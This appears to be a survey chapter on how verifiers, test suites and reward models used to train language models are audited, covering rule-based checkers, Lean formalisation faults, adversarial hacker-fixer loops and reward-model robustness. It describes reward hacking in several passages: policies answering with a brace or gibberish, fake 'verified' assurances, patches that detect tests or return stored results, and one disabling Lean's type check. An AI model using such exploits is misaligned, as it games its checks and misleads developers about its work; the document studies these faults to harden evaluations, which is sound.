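In *From Accuracy to Robustness*, Huang, Zeng and colleagues (2025) took 1,000 problems from each of four mathematics training sets, collected two answers to each problem, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o label all 8,000 answers as correct or incorrect. Human labels for 1,000 of the answers agreed closely with GPT-4o's. The paper reports *precision*, the share of accepted answers that are correct (one minus the error share), and *recall*, the share of correct answers that the checker accepts (one minus the false-negative rate).

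On answers from a strong reasoning model, three popular rule-based checkers had precision above 99% and average recall of 86%. On the hardest of the four datasets, recall dropped to 78%. On a set of general science questions, Math-Verify's recall was only 47%. Recall was also lower on answers from stronger models, because these models solve problems whose answers are complicated to write down. A checker that was adequate for one policy may therefore reject more correct answers from a stronger one.

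*TinyV* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) measured how often a rule-based checker, Prime Verifier, was wrong when it rejected an answer. A model answered each of more than 250,000 problems four times, and the checker rejected 226,000 of the answers that had a properly boxed result. Two language models then reviewed the rejected answers, and both judged 87,000 of them, or 38.5%, to be correct. A manual check of 200 of these found that 199 were correct. The checker usually rejected correct answers because of words mixed into the answer, formatting, or differences of notation, such as an interval in place of an inequality.

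This figure is a share of rejected answers, although the paper's abstract presents it as a share of all model answers. It also differs from the false-negative rate, which is the share of correct answers that the checker rejects. The four attempts per problem produced more than a million answers. If, for example, the checker accepted 700,000 of them and all were correct, the 87,000 wrongly rejected answers would be about 11% of the 787,000 correct ones.

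Even so, false negatives of this kind waste a good deal of training. Early in one of Xu and colleagues' runs, Prime Verifier marked every answer wrong for half of the prompts, while the language models did so for only 35%. So for about 15% of prompts, the policy had solved the problem at least once, but every answer earned zero and the prompt contributed nothing to the update.

### Wrong reference answers

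A checker can pass every test so far and still grade answers against a wrong key. Metamorphic testing cannot find this fault because it starts from the key. Figures collected by Gupta and Joshi suggest that the fault is common. Errors affect 11% of the reference solutions in HumanEval, a programming benchmark, and about 20% of the labels in PRM800K, a collection of graded reasoning steps. In a sample of database-query tasks, 62% had annotation errors.

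Reviewing rejected answers can reveal such errors. The two language models in the TinyV study also found three questions with wrong reference answers while re-examining Prime Verifier's rejections.

Liu and colleagues gave the problem its own label, *invalid*, in their test set VerifierBench. They started with more than 1.3 million answers by over 50 models, discarded the cases that weak judges already agreed on, and sent the remaining disputes to human annotators, who could mark each answer correct, incorrect or invalid. About 7% of the test set is labelled invalid. General models such as GPT-4o were much worse at recognising invalid answers than correct or incorrect ones.

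The invalid label covers both questions that are ambiguous or have a wrong reference answer and outputs that break off or repeat themselves endlessly. A developer should remove or repair a bad question, but should give a broken output no reward. The paper's main results also count invalid cases as incorrect, so a checker can get credit for rejecting a correct answer that conflicts with a wrong reference answer.

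A wrong entry in the answer key affects only one question, but it is hard to detect. A policy that answers that question correctly is marked wrong every time, so the question looks hard in the record.

### Benchmarks for checkers

Two unrelated benchmarks are called *VerifyBench*. The one by Yan, Jiang and colleagues (2025) pairs each of 1,000 reasoning questions with one correct and one wrong answer, and at least two people labelled every answer. Because exactly half the answers are correct, J is twice the accuracy minus one. The best judge, OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b, scored 95.85% (J = 0.92). Math-Verify, a formula checker, scored 66.95% (J = 0.34). It scored 85.6% on numeric answers but little better than chance on multiple-choice and text answers, which it is not built to check.

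Language-model judges depend heavily on the reference answer. Without it, Qwen3-32B's accuracy dropped from 95.8% to 78.9%. A wrong reference answer is therefore a problem for these judges too.

A harder set of 1,000 answers contains cases on which five strong language models split three to two. Of the 1,000 answers, 709 are wrong, so a program that rejected everything would score 70.9%. GPT-4o scored barely higher, at 72.6%, and Llama-3.3-70B scored 54.7%. The largest CompassVerifier, a 32-billion-parameter model that Liu and colleagues trained to check answers, tied with gpt-oss-120b at 87.9%. Comparing scores on the two sets requires knowing what share of the answers in each set is wrong. Yan and colleagues note that larger models tended to accept wrong answers.

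The other benchmark, *VerifyBench* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026), has 3,989 university-level or competition questions in mathematics, physics, chemistry and biology, all answered by one model, QwQ-32B. The researchers varied whether the checker received the whole solution or only the boxed result, and whether it could write 8 tokens or about 4,000. With the 8-token limit, every judge that reasons before its verdict ran out of space and produced no valid judgement, so this setting alone can determine whether a model is usable as a checker. Accuracy also varied by subject. The specialist checker xVerify-9B-C reached 96.2% in chemistry and 82.8% in mathematics under the same conditions.

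The recall figures in this benchmark need checking before anyone relies on them. One judge's accuracy in chemistry is 89.45% under both output limits, but its recall is 82.2% under one and 93.6% under the other.

### Did better checkers train better policies?

Over a wide range of quality, checkers that scored higher on benchmarks trained better models. Yan and colleagues trained copies of one small model with five different checkers, including judges that had scored from 61% to 95% on their benchmark. The better judges produced larger gains in mathematics, and weak ones could leave the model worse than before training. Liu and colleagues obtained better models with CompassVerifier than with Math-Verify.

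The results for TinyV are more mixed. TinyV is a small language model that re-examines only the answers that Prime Verifier has rejected, and it adds about 6% to training compute. Across four benchmarks, it raised a 7-billion-parameter model's average from 51.8% to 54.5%. Nearly all of that gain came from one benchmark, which the researchers built from answers that are hard to verify. On the other three, the average rose by only 0.2 points. Prime Verifier graded those three, though, and might have rejected some of the correct answers that the new policy learned to give.

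Among checkers of reasonable quality, offline accuracy poorly predicted the policy's score after training. Huang and colleagues ran the rule-based checker Math-Verify first, passed the answers it rejected to a language model, and accepted an answer if either checker did. This recovers correct answers that Math-Verify missed, but it also adds the language model's false positives. The table gives offline results on answers that Math-Verify had not accepted, and the policy's average score on six mathematics benchmarks after training.

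| Second checker | Precision | Recall | Score after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | – | 55.0 |
| General 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model | 0.68 | 0.49 | 57.3 |
| The same model, fine-tuned to check answers | 0.73 | 0.62 | 55.6 |
| General-Verifier, a specialist checker | 0.90 | 0.86 | 57.0 |

Fine-tuning the checker improved both offline measures but made the training result worse. At around step 450, the reward jumped, but GPT-4o's grades for the same policy did not. The policy had started answering with a single symbol, such as an opening brace, or with long stretches of gibberish, and the fine-tuned checker accepted these answers. Accuracy then fell and the run collapsed. The 55.6 in the table comes from the run's best checkpoint, so it understates the damage.

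The offline set could not have revealed this, because it contained sincere attempts at the problems, and none of them gave a brace as the answer. The researchers then tried 13 kinds of fake answer on about 470 problems. When the fake answer was only an assurance that the answer was correct and had been verified, one small mathematics model accepted it 77.9% of the time. The xVerify checkers, which give a verdict without writing out any reasoning, accepted at most 1.1% of the fake answers of any main kind. A further training run with a checker of this type showed no reward hacking.

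Attack rates did not reliably predict which checker a policy would exploit, either. Gibberish fooled the general model in the table 20.8% of the time and its fine-tuned version only 10.6%, yet the fine-tuned version was the one a policy exploited with gibberish. The outcome presumably depends on which fake answers the policy happens to try and how consistently they earn reward, but one run per checker is too few to confirm this. The later section on training experiments covers runs in which researchers planted the errors themselves.

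### What a Lean proof leaves unchecked

Lean avoids most of these difficulties. Its *kernel*, the small core program that checks each step of a proof, does not rely on guesses about whether two expressions match. But someone has to translate the original problem into a formal statement, and the kernel cannot check whether the translation is accurate.

Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026), in *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, looked for translation errors in five widely used Lean benchmarks. Some formal statements omit part of the problem. One keeps an inequality but drops the instruction to determine when equality holds, so a prover can pass without doing that part. Others contain contradictory assumptions, from which a prover can derive anything. A problem in the benchmark CombiBench concerned the shortest period of a repeating pattern, and the formal version required that no smaller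 number be a period. Zero counts as a smaller number in Lean, and every pattern trivially has period zero, so the assumptions could never all be true.

Lean's arithmetic conventions also change the meaning of statements without warning. Subtraction of natural numbers stops at zero, so 2 − 3 = 0, and division by zero gives zero. The claim that (a − b) + b = a is true for ordinary numbers, but for natural numbers in Lean it fails at a = 2 and b = 3, where the left side is 3. A theorem that depends on this claim may have no proof.

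The researchers wrote programs that search for such hazards and ran them on 13 versions of the five benchmarks, about 10,300 problems in all. The programs produced 4,833 findings. This is not a count of faulty problems, because many findings are only warnings, for instance that a statement divides by something without ruling out zero, and one statement can trigger several. The same problem can also appear in more than one version, and seven of the 13 are versions of miniF2F.

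Machine-checkable certificates, such as counterexamples, support 398 findings. Half of those, 199, share one cause in one benchmark, DeepSeek's ProverBench. Its files use *axioms*, statements that Lean accepts without proof. If the claim to be proved is itself an axiom, a prover can finish by citing it.

Programs of this kind cannot check whether a well-formed statement expresses the intended problem. Ammanamanchi and colleagues tested language models on this task, using 92 problems with known labels. GPT-5.2 found 91% of the errors, but only 24% of its flags were correct, so a person still has to read every flagged statement.

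These faults push scores in opposite directions. The researchers ran two provers on 20 problems whose statements they had shown to be defective, and neither solved any. After the researchers corrected the statements, one prover solved three problems and the other solved two. In the ProofNet benchmark, repairing statements that were too weak lowered the pass rates. A benchmark with both kinds of fault can produce a plausible total score even when the results for most of the affected problems are wrong.

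In training, a statement that is impossible to prove would only waste attempts. One with contradictory assumptions is potentially worse than a wrong answer key, because a policy can begin every proof by looking for a contradiction in the assumptions and collect the reward whenever it finds one. Provers do find unintended ways to succeed. Harmonic's system Aristotle solved a problem from the mathematician Paul Erdős's list by proving a formal version weaker than the one Erdős had meant. Nobody had noticed the weakness until the proof turned out to be trivial.

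The software around the kernel needs testing too. In Lean versions before 4.20.0, a search command called "apply?" could report success even though no theorem had passed the kernel's check. At least three proofs claimed for DeepSeek-Prover-V2 relied on this bug. Another command, "native_decide", depends on Lean's whole compiler as well as the kernel, and compiler bugs have allowed proofs of false statements. Ammanamanchi and colleagues advise developers to use a patched version, list the axioms behind each proof, and make the reward at least as strict as the final evaluation. Lean's community has released a stricter evaluator, Comparator, that restricts axioms and forbids unsafe commands, though the researchers say it does not address faults like the "apply?" bug.

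## Attempts to pass code and agent tests with wrong work

Rewritten answers and labelled samples test a checker on answers the auditor already has. In an adversarial audit, a person or model deliberately produces new, wrong work and tries to get it past the tests. Code is an obvious target because a test suite tries only a few of the inputs a program might receive. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) therefore recommends treating a passing *patch*, a set of changes to a program's code, as only "a hypothesis about correctness". It cites a project that added tests to SWE-bench, a benchmark of real bug reports, and found 345 incorrect patches that had passed the original tests.

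### Confirming that a passing patch is wrong

In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) attacked 49 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, a screened subset of SWE-bench. Each task has a test suite and a reference solution, which is the fix the project's developers adopted. The audit has five stages.

1. An attacking model reads the bug report, the tests and the first 30 lines of the reference solution. It proposes up to three patches that should pass the tests without fixing the bug.
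2. The test suite runs on each patch in which the attacker has enough confidence.
3. A program compares the text of each passing patch with the reference solution. If they differ, another model writes a script that calls the changed code on 6 to 12 inputs, and the script runs on both versions. A task is *hackable* if a passing patch gives a different result from the reference on any input.
4. A model writes a new test to block the exploit.
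5. The new test runs on the reference solution and on the exploit. It counts as a repair only if the reference passes and the exploit fails.

With Claude Sonnet 4 as the attacker, the comparison in stage 3 lowered the hackability rate from 28.6% to 22.4%. In total, 25 of 127 patches passed, on 14 tasks, but on three of those tasks every passing patch was the reference fix, apart from trivial differences. The problem was larger when Rajan hid the reference solution from a stronger attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, with 28 of its 91 passing patches matching the reference. When the correct fix is short, an attacker may solve the task because that is the easiest way to pass.

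The crudest exploits worked only on the test. One patch changed its behaviour only when the test functions were running, and another handled only the file names in the test. Others were partial fixes, which are harder to classify because a patch that behaves differently from the reference may still be a valid solution. Rajan read the passing patches from the first attacker and found clear hacks on 8 of the 49 tasks (16.3%). On 4 tasks (8.2%), the patch behaved differently from the reference on an input that the bug report describes.

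### One test suite, several hackability rates

The table gives the results for the same 49 tasks. The figures for Claude Sonnet 5.5 cover three runs, with the average in brackets.

| Attacker | Tasks with a passing patch | Hackable tasks | Difference on an input in the bug report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4, shown part of the reference | 14 | 11 (22.4%) | 4 (8.2%) |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5, shown part of the reference | 31–33 | 28–29 (57.8%) | 9–12 (21.8%) |
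| Claude Sonnet 5.5, not shown the reference | 22–28 | 14–18 (32.0%) | 3–7 (10.2%) |

A hackability rate thus depends on both the test suite and the attacker, including what the attacker can see and how many times it tries. When the stronger attacker had the reference excerpt, each run exploited 28 or 29 tasks, but the three runs together exploited 35, or 71%. A rate reported without the attacker's name, access and number of attempts is little help in predicting how the tests will hold up against the next model.

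These figures don't estimate how often a policy would cheat in training. A policy usually sees neither the reference solution nor the tests, and nobody tells it to cheat. But it makes far more than three attempts, and training reinforces the ones that pass. The tasks also come from only 2 of the benchmark's 12 software projects.

Newer benchmarks have weaknesses too. Rajan gave Claude Sonnet 5.5 one attempt per task without the tests and another with them. The model exploited 23 of 100 sampled tasks in SWE-bench Pro V2, which engineers had just spent 404 hours repairing. It also exploited 9 of 112 tasks in DeepSWE, a benchmark with tasks and tests written from scratch, and 2 of 62 in Terminal-Bench 4.1, a set of command-line tasks. In one of those two, a Lean task, the submission switched off the kernel's type check.

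It is less clear how much weak tests inflate published scores. Across 134 public submissions, solve rates were 28.6 percentage points higher on tasks that the attacker, Claude Sonnet 5.5, had hacked than on other tasks of the same rated difficulty. But the gap was almost as large (27.1 points) for all tasks the attacker had passed by any means, including the correct fix, so most of the difference reflects how easy the tasks are to pass. Pooled results from the three attacker runs still showed a modest additional effect of hackability (p = 0.014).

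### Wrong fixes in released training data

Rajan applied the same comparison to training data from the SWE-smith project, which released 5,016 records of coding agents at work. The project's developers had used these records to fine-tune a model, SWE-agent-LM-32B. They had kept each record because its patch passed the tests, so the tests determined what the model learned from, much as a reward would.

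Of 873 patches compared with the reference by execution, 530 behaved differently on some input, and 169 (19.4%) did so on a case described in the task. A language model then reviewed those 169 and judged 60 (6.9% of the 873) to be wrong fixes. Most of the others differed in harmless ways, such as ordering or formatting. A second model, which did not see the first verdicts, confirmed 56 of the 60 and marked 32 more as wrong. The rate of wrong fixes is therefore 6.4% if both models must agree and 10.5% if one verdict is enough.

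One of the wrong fixes recognised the test's random seeds and returned answers from a prepared table. Another removed the encryption and signature checks from a login component, and the tests still passed.

In a second training set, R2E-Gym, 5.4% of 485 patches were wrong. In NVIDIA's Open-SWE-Traces, the figure was 2.3% of 384. These are error shares, the fraction of accepted answers that are wrong. The first two are slightly too high as estimates for all rewarded patches, because Rajan did not probe patches identical to the reference, which made up about 7% and 14% of those extracted. A script with a dozen inputs can also miss a difference, which may make the estimates too low. No person labelled any of these cases.

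### Repair tests that reject the reference solution

Language models are much worse at repairing tests than at finding gaps in them. In one run, a model wrote 111 tests to block exploits. Of the 105 that ran to a clear result, 65 (61.9%) failed on the reference solution. The faults were ordinary programming mistakes, such as importing a module from the wrong place or expecting the opposite of a function's documented behaviour. Adding such a test to a training environment would make the verifier reject correct work.

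A language-model judge did not reliably catch these mistakes. Rajan asked the judge whether each test would block the corresponding exploit, then ran the tests to check its answers. Over four runs, the judge said yes 92 times. Running the tests could settle 61 of those answers, and only 31 of the 61 were right.

The kind of error depended on whether the system had first discarded tests that the reference solution failed. Without this filter, the judge approved a test that would reject the correct fix in 14 of the 19 verdicts that execution could settle. With the filter, it approved a test that both the reference solution and the exploit passed in 16 of 42. Such tests do no damage, but the exploit still passes while the record shows the problem as fixed. In the unfiltered run, the judge reported that 7 of the 8 hackable tasks had been repaired, and execution confirmed one.

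Execution also exposed two bugs in Rajan's own software. A later run had overwritten the file of exploits, so in some repair runs, 19 of the 20 targeted exploits were not the verified ones. Separately, a script applied the parts of a patch that fit, dropped the rest and ran the tests anyway. Neither bug produced an error message. The paper's first version had reported 9 of 11 tasks as repaired, based on the judge's assessment.

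The current version counts a repair only when the new test passes on the reference solution and fails on the wrong patch. By this standard, Rajan's system repaired the tests for 290 of the 324 wrong fixes eventually found in the SWE-smith data and for all nine in NVIDIA's. Each new test blocks one known wrong patch, but it may miss a variation on the same trick or reject a valid solution that differs from the reference.

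### Which differences count as errors

Two audits of DeepSWE show how much an audit's result depends on its last step, deciding whether a difference matters. Rajan examined 1,344 passing patches from five leading models and judged 12 (0.9%) wrong. *TESTJACK* (Yao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 2,848 passing patches and rejected 43.5%.

Yao and colleagues had a model list the requirements in the task description and write tests for those that a patch might violate. They kept a test only if the reference passed, the patch failed, and a second model agreed that the description required the behaviour. Similarly, in Rajan's execution stage, 542 of the 1,344 patches (40%) gave a different answer on a stated requirement. Two model reviewers agreed that 47 of these were wrong, and a stricter review left 12. The audits used different models and patches, so the comparison is rough, but most of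 the gap seems to come from the standard for calling a patch wrong, not from how many differences each found.

Across five benchmarks, Yao and colleagues rejected 34.4% of 4,487 passing patches. To reduce the work, they also tried auditing only a few patches per task and reusing the resulting tests on all the others. On DeepSWE, this method caught 72.7% of the patches that the full audit had rejected, but it rejected 64% of all passing patches, and rejecting the same number at random would have caught about 64%. The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to vague task descriptions. If they are right, better tests will not resolve it until someone decides what each task requires.

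### Work done correctly, with something extra

An agent can do damage while completing its task. Program specifications therefore separate the *postcondition*, that the requested change happened, from the *frame condition*, that nothing else changed. In *Finding Side-Effect Loopholes in AppWorld and WorkArena Verifiers*, Abrich (2026) tested whether two widely used agent benchmarks check both. AppWorld simulates everyday apps for payments, music and messages. In WorkArena, agents fill in forms and place orders on ServiceNow, a platform for office administration.

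The method is *mutation testing*, which programmers use to assess a test suite by putting deliberate faults into a program and counting how many the tests detect. Abrich instead put faults into a correct run of the task. Each edited run left out a step, changed a value or added an action nobody had requested. A separate check read the resulting data before the benchmark's verifier graded the run, because some edits have no effect, as when a run "likes" the same song twice.

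The AppWorld and WorkArena verifiers both checked the postcondition well. AppWorld's verifier rejected all 168 runs with missing or wrong work. WorkArena's verifier rejected 84 of 93, and the nine it accepted were correct because the omitted field already held the right value by default.

The tests sometimes missed violations of the frame condition, which requires that a run change nothing beyond what the task asks for. In one AppWorld task, the correct run sends payment requests to three coworkers who have not paid their share of a dinner. Abrich repeated the last request, so one coworker received it twice, and the tests still passed. They matched new requests to expected shares by recipient, which merged the duplicate with the original, and no test counted the requests. Across 48 AppWorld tasks, repeating the last action created an extra record in 15, and the tests accepted 6 of those.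 The six are three variants each of two task templates, so they represent two separate faults.

WorkArena tries to detect unrequested changes with a script on the page that sets a warning flag when the agent changes a field outside the task. But submitting the form loads a new page, and the flag usually disappears before the verifier reads it. Abrich had complete comparisons for 36 runs in which the agent filled in an extra field, and the verifier passed all of them when it ran only once, after submission. When it ran after every entry, it caught most extra fields but still passed all eight runs in which the last entry was an unrequested text field or link to another record.

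Abrich wrote the edits after reading the verifiers' source code, so these counts show that particular gaps exist but don't measure how common such gaps are. Three published reinforcement learning methods train on a set of AppWorld tasks that includes the dinner payments. All three calculate the reward from the test results alone, so a run with a duplicate request earns the same reward as a correct one. Unlike an exploit that replaces the work, the duplicate gives the policy no advantage over doing the task properly, so training would neither encourage nor correct duplicate requests.

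Agents sometimes repeat requests without being prompted to. In AppWorld's published baseline runs, 29 of the 249 runs that created a payment request sent the same call twice, although all 29 failed their tests. An agent might repeat a call when it cannot tell whether the first one went through.

The repairs were simple. A test that counts the new records rejected all six duplicates and accepted the six correct runs. It also accepted 13 earlier runs by real agents that the original tests had passed. In one of those 13, the agent had started playing music without being asked. The original tests missed this, and so did the new one, because it checks only the number of new records. With the flag stored outside the page, the WorkArena verifier rejected all 12 faulty runs and accepted all 12 correct ones. Abrich suggests comparing the whole final state with the expected one, but the comparison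 would have to allow for timestamps and for tasks with several valid outcomes.

Mutation can also find faults that attacks miss. Terminal-Bench-Science grades scientific outputs such as fitted parameters. Rajan instructed an agent to cheat on it, and the agent passed none of the 61 tasks it finished. Rajan then mutated the reference outputs by rescaling them or deleting values, and 5 of 40 graders accepted clearly wrong results. One of these graders checked only a table's row count and minimum value, so it gave full reward to a table whose locations were all missing.

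### Automated attack and repair

Many verifiers need repair, and repairing them by hand is slow. In *Hardening Agent Benchmarks with Adversarial Hacker-Fixer Loops*, Zhong, Segal and colleagues (2026) told three leading models to cheat on 1,968 command-line tasks without showing them the verifiers. The models succeeded on 323 tasks, or 16%. A follow-up paper by several of the same researchers reports success on 409 of 1,860 tasks for what appears to be the same set of attacks. The counts may differ because the follow-up treats overlapping tasks differently.

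That follow-up, *Scalable Weak-to-Strong Verifier Hardening for Agent Environments* (Zeng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), automates the repairs. The system first moves the verifier into a separate environment and copies over only the files the task is supposed to produce, so the agent can no longer tamper with the verifier directly. Next, a model acting as the hacker reads the verifier's code and tries to earn the reward without doing the task. When it succeeds, a fixer changes the verifier or the list of files to copy.

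A repair must pass three checks before the system adopts it. A reviewer must confirm that the repair has not changed what the task requires, known valid solutions must still pass, and a fresh solver must complete the task without seeing the verifier. The hacker then attacks the repaired version, for up to 15 rounds.

The hardening used a relatively weak model, GPT-5.6-Luna, and the evaluation used stronger ones. The table gives the share of Claude Opus 5's attempts that succeeded on 102 tasks from Terminal Bench.

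| Type of attempt | Original | Verifier isolated | After all repairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest attempt at the task | 93.1% | 94.4% | 91.2% |
| Attack with no hints | 69.9% | 30.1% | 12.1% |
| Attack with a list of known exploits | 95.4% | 18.3% | 5.2% |
| Attack with the verifier's code | 99.3% | 96.1% | 63.1% |

Isolation accounted for most of the protection against known exploits but provided almost none against an attacker that could read the verifier. The repairs made such attacks less successful, but nearly two-thirds still succeeded.

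Attacks with no hints succeeded 12.1% of the time overall, but the successes were concentrated in some very weak tasks. At least one of three attacks succeeded on 17.6% of the tasks, and on those tasks about two in three attempts succeeded. A policy that began to look for shortcuts would find them quickly. The percentages also depend on another language model, which judged whether each passing attempt had cheated or solved the task.

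Honest success rates fell only a little on Terminal Bench but more on SETA, a collection of automatically generated tasks, where Claude Opus 5's rate fell from 95.3% to 90.3% and Gemini 3.1 Pro's from 92.5% to 84.5%. The losses are much larger without the three checks. On Terminal Bench, Claude Opus 5's honest success rate fell to 71.2% under a version of the system that lacked them.

Zhong and colleagues saw an extreme case of repairs blocking honest solutions in KernelBench, where models write fast programs for graphics processors. Their loop, in which a fixer repaired the verifier, checked each repair only against the reference solution. That solution did not use the standard method for loading custom code, so the repairs blocked the method along with the exploits. The final verifier stopped every attack in the evaluation but also rejected every honest solution, until the researchers had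 the fixer relax two of the verifier's defences.

A verifier may still be exploitable after the hacker in its repair loop stops finding exploits. On one KernelBench task, after the system had made three repairs, the hacker submitted a program that returned correct results during the correctness check and worthless ones during the timed run. After a fourth repair, the hacker's next program reused stored results. The hacker found no more exploits after the fifth repair, but Claude Opus 5 still found a way to make a program look faster than it was.

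### Repairs before and during training

Developers of commercial models also repair their training environments (described in a later section), but most published tests of hardening stop before training starts. Lu, Mao and colleagues compared repairs before training with repairs during it in *Online Environment Repair for Coding Agents* (2026). They built 256 coding tasks with known kinds of weakness and trained a small model that had already seen examples of cheating. Without repairs, 36.9% of the model's answers over the whole training run were exploits.

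Using the untrained policy to search for weaknesses before training fixed only nine tasks, and the exploit rate stayed at 37.2%. In the online version, the policy keeps the reward for a detected exploit, but the system repairs the task for later steps and copies the repair to similar tasks. This lowered the exploit rate to 0.06%.

Timing explains less of that improvement than the comparison suggests. When the researchers also copied the early repairs to similar tasks, they fixed 192 of the 256 tasks before training began, and the exploit rate was 0.05%. The online version reached the remaining 64 tasks, whose weaknesses the initial policy had never found. It also solved more of the unseen test problems within eight attempts (46.7% against 41.7%), although with 120 problems the confidence intervals overlap widely. Copying repairs works this well only when tasks share weaknesses. These tasks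 did by design, since they came from eight templates with 32 tasks each.

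## Tests of learned reward models and judges

A learned reward model scores answers using parameters fitted to examples of preferred answers, so auditors have to infer its faults from the scores it gives to answers they choose. When an attack exposes a gap in a test suite, an engineer can add a test, but a learned reward model has no list of tests to extend.

### Fitting a reward model to preferences

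Each training example is a prompt with two answers, one *chosen* and one *rejected* by a person, a program or another model. As Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues explain in *RewardBench 2* (2025), the usual method gives each answer a score and converts the two scores into a probability, using a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952:

probability that the chosen answer wins = e^(chosen score) ÷ (e^(chosen score) + e^(rejected score))

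Suppose the scores are 2.0 and 0.5. Then e^2.0 is about 7.39 and e^0.5 about 1.65, so the probability is 7.39 ÷ 9.04, or 0.82. The loss for the pair is the negative logarithm of this probability, 0.20. With the scores swapped, the probability would be 0.18 and the loss 1.70. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the average loss, and the gradient with respect to the scores is about 4.5 times as large for the pair in the wrong order.

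Only the difference between a reward model's scores for two answers to the same prompt matters, so adding 10 to both scores changes nothing. A score of 2.0 means little without another answer's score to compare it with. For the same reason, a reward model has no false-positive rate until someone picks a cut-off score.

Benchmarks usually report *accuracy*, the share of pairs in which the chosen answer has the higher score. A pair scored 2.0 and 0.5 counts as correct, and so does a pair scored 0.51 and 0.50, but the two affect reinforcement learning differently. Malik and colleagues cite research showing that the spread of a reward model's scores, as well as its accuracy, affects training.

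### Current benchmarks and scores

RewardBench 2 is harder than a test that uses pairs of answers. Most of its 1,865 prompts come with one correct answer and three wrong ones, so guessing scores 25% on them. The prompts cover factual accuracy, precise instructions (such as avoiding a certain letter), mathematics, safety and relevance, plus a set of questions with several equally good answers. The best model in the paper's table, Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, averaged 84.1%, with 98.4% on relevance but only 66.3% on precise instructions.

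That model still did well in a June 2026 comparison in *Skill-RM*. The comparison also used RM-Bench, whose pairs test sensitivity to subtle errors and style, and JudgeBench, which tests language-model judges.

| Grader | RewardBench 2 | RM-Bench | JudgeBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model | 84.1 | 92.8 | 80.0 |
| Auto-Rubric-Qwen3-32B, a judge with rubrics | 82.3 | 88.1 | 80.9 |
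| RRM-32B, a judge that reasons first | 70.1 | 85.4 | 76.0 |
| Rubric-RM-8B, a judge with rubrics and five votes | 67.3 | 80.6 | 44.4 |

Scores from different papers may not be comparable, even on the same benchmark. *RM-OPD* (2026) splits each four-way question in RewardBench 2 into three pairs. A model that answers 70.1% of the four-way questions correctly gets at least one pair wrong on each question it misses, so its accuracy on pairs could be anywhere from 70.1% to 90.0%. This may explain why *R-Align* (2026), which describes its tests as pairwise, puts RRM-32B roughly level with a model that scored 87.9%.

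A reward model can also do well on average but badly on one kind of attack. *HARVE* (2026) tested eight open-source reward models on pairs of one sound answer and one "hacked" answer. On average, the models scored the sound answer higher in 67.5% to 84.1% of pairs. On "hedge stripping", an attack which presumably removes an answer's expressions of doubt, one model did so in 21.4% of pairs and another in 40.0%, both below the 50% expected from guessing. The largest model, with 20 billion parameters, did worse than several smaller ones on most kinds of attack.

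### Whether scores predict the trained policy

Benchmark scores are a good guide to how well reward models perform in *best-of-N* sampling, in which a fixed policy writes N answers and the system returns the one with the highest reward score. Malik and colleagues tested 113 reward models with N = 16 on seven sets of tasks and found a correlation of 0.87 between RewardBench 2 scores and best-of-N performance. *RM-Bench* (2024) had reported a similar link for code and mathematics.

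The link is much weaker when the policy trains on the scores. Malik and colleagues used 17 reward models to train the same policy with PPO (proximal policy optimisation), an older relative of GRPO. The policy initially averaged 54.1 on nine evaluations. Very poor reward models produced poor policies, but those with benchmark scores from 49.8 to 68.5 all led to about the same result, close to the 60.3 of a comparison model trained directly on the preferences. Some of the highest-scoring reward models, which had a different base model than the policy or were trained on different prompts, led to much worse results. Malik and colleagues therefore advise developers to apply the training recipe of a high-scoring reward model to their own base model.

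*R-Align* trained two copies of Qwen3-8B, one with rewards from RRM-32B and the other with rewards from Qwen3-14B. The two judges had similar scores on three benchmarks, and reward rose steadily in both runs. On outside evaluations, the policy trained with Qwen3-14B kept improving, but the one trained with RRM-32B got much worse. Qwen3-14B may have had an advantage because it comes from the same model family as the policy.

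In *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (2024), the top reward models' scores on the original RewardBench correlated negatively with the quality of the policies they trained. *Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can match individual users' preferences. In its reported results, it predicted PPO results best among three benchmarks of this kind, but its rank correlation was only 0.37. All the rank correlations it reports are multiples of 1/35, which suggests that each ranking covered just six reward models, too few to distinguish 0.37 from chance.

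Accuracy predicts the policy's performance poorly partly because it counts every wrongly ordered pair equally, including pairs of answers that the policy never produces. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) proposes versions of accuracy that weight each error by its likely harm to training. These versions usually predicted performance better than plain accuracy did, though the correlation was sometimes still weak.

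### Testing for lost confidence

Benchmark prompts are also tidier than real ones. Pan and colleagues point out that even a small rewording produces a text the reward model has probably never seen, so its scores can shift. *Reward Auditor* (Zang, Wei and colleagues, 2026) tests for such shifts statistically.

The test applies ten kinds of change to pairs from RM-Bench. Five alter the prompt by adding quotation marks for emphasis, odd spacing around punctuation, a random username, a random web link, or typing errors. The other five alter the answers through synonyms, greater length, structured formatting, translation, or translation combined with formatting. The reward model's *confidence* in a pair is the Bradley–Terry probability that the better answer wins. The *loss* is the drop in confidence after a change, so a fall from 0.82 to 0.70 is a loss of 0.12. The *effect size* is the average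 loss over all pairs divided by the standard deviation of the losses.

The auditor next checks whether chance could explain the loss. If the change had no systematic effect, losses and gains would be equally likely, so a program flips the sign of each pair's difference at random, recalculates the result, and repeats this many times. If 60 of 9,999 repetitions give a result at least as bad as the real one, the p-value is (60 + 1) ÷ (9,999 + 1), or 0.0061. The auditor then corrects for testing ten changes at once. The reward model fails if the loss is statistically significant and the effect size exceeds a margin the auditor has chosen.

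The margin applies to the effect size, so a mean loss of 0.01 with a standard deviation of 0.02 (effect size 0.5) counts as worse than a mean loss of 0.10 with a standard deviation of 0.40 (effect size 0.25). The significance test compares the loss with zero, not with the margin, so a failure is good evidence of some loss but weaker evidence that the true loss exceeds the margin.

On chat conversations, translating the answers significantly lowered the confidence of 22 of the 26 reward models tested. Substituting synonyms did so for 20, and adding a random web link to the prompt did so for 13. These drops were much rarer in mathematics and code. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B is the leader on RewardBench 2, but its confidence fell significantly under six of the ten changes.

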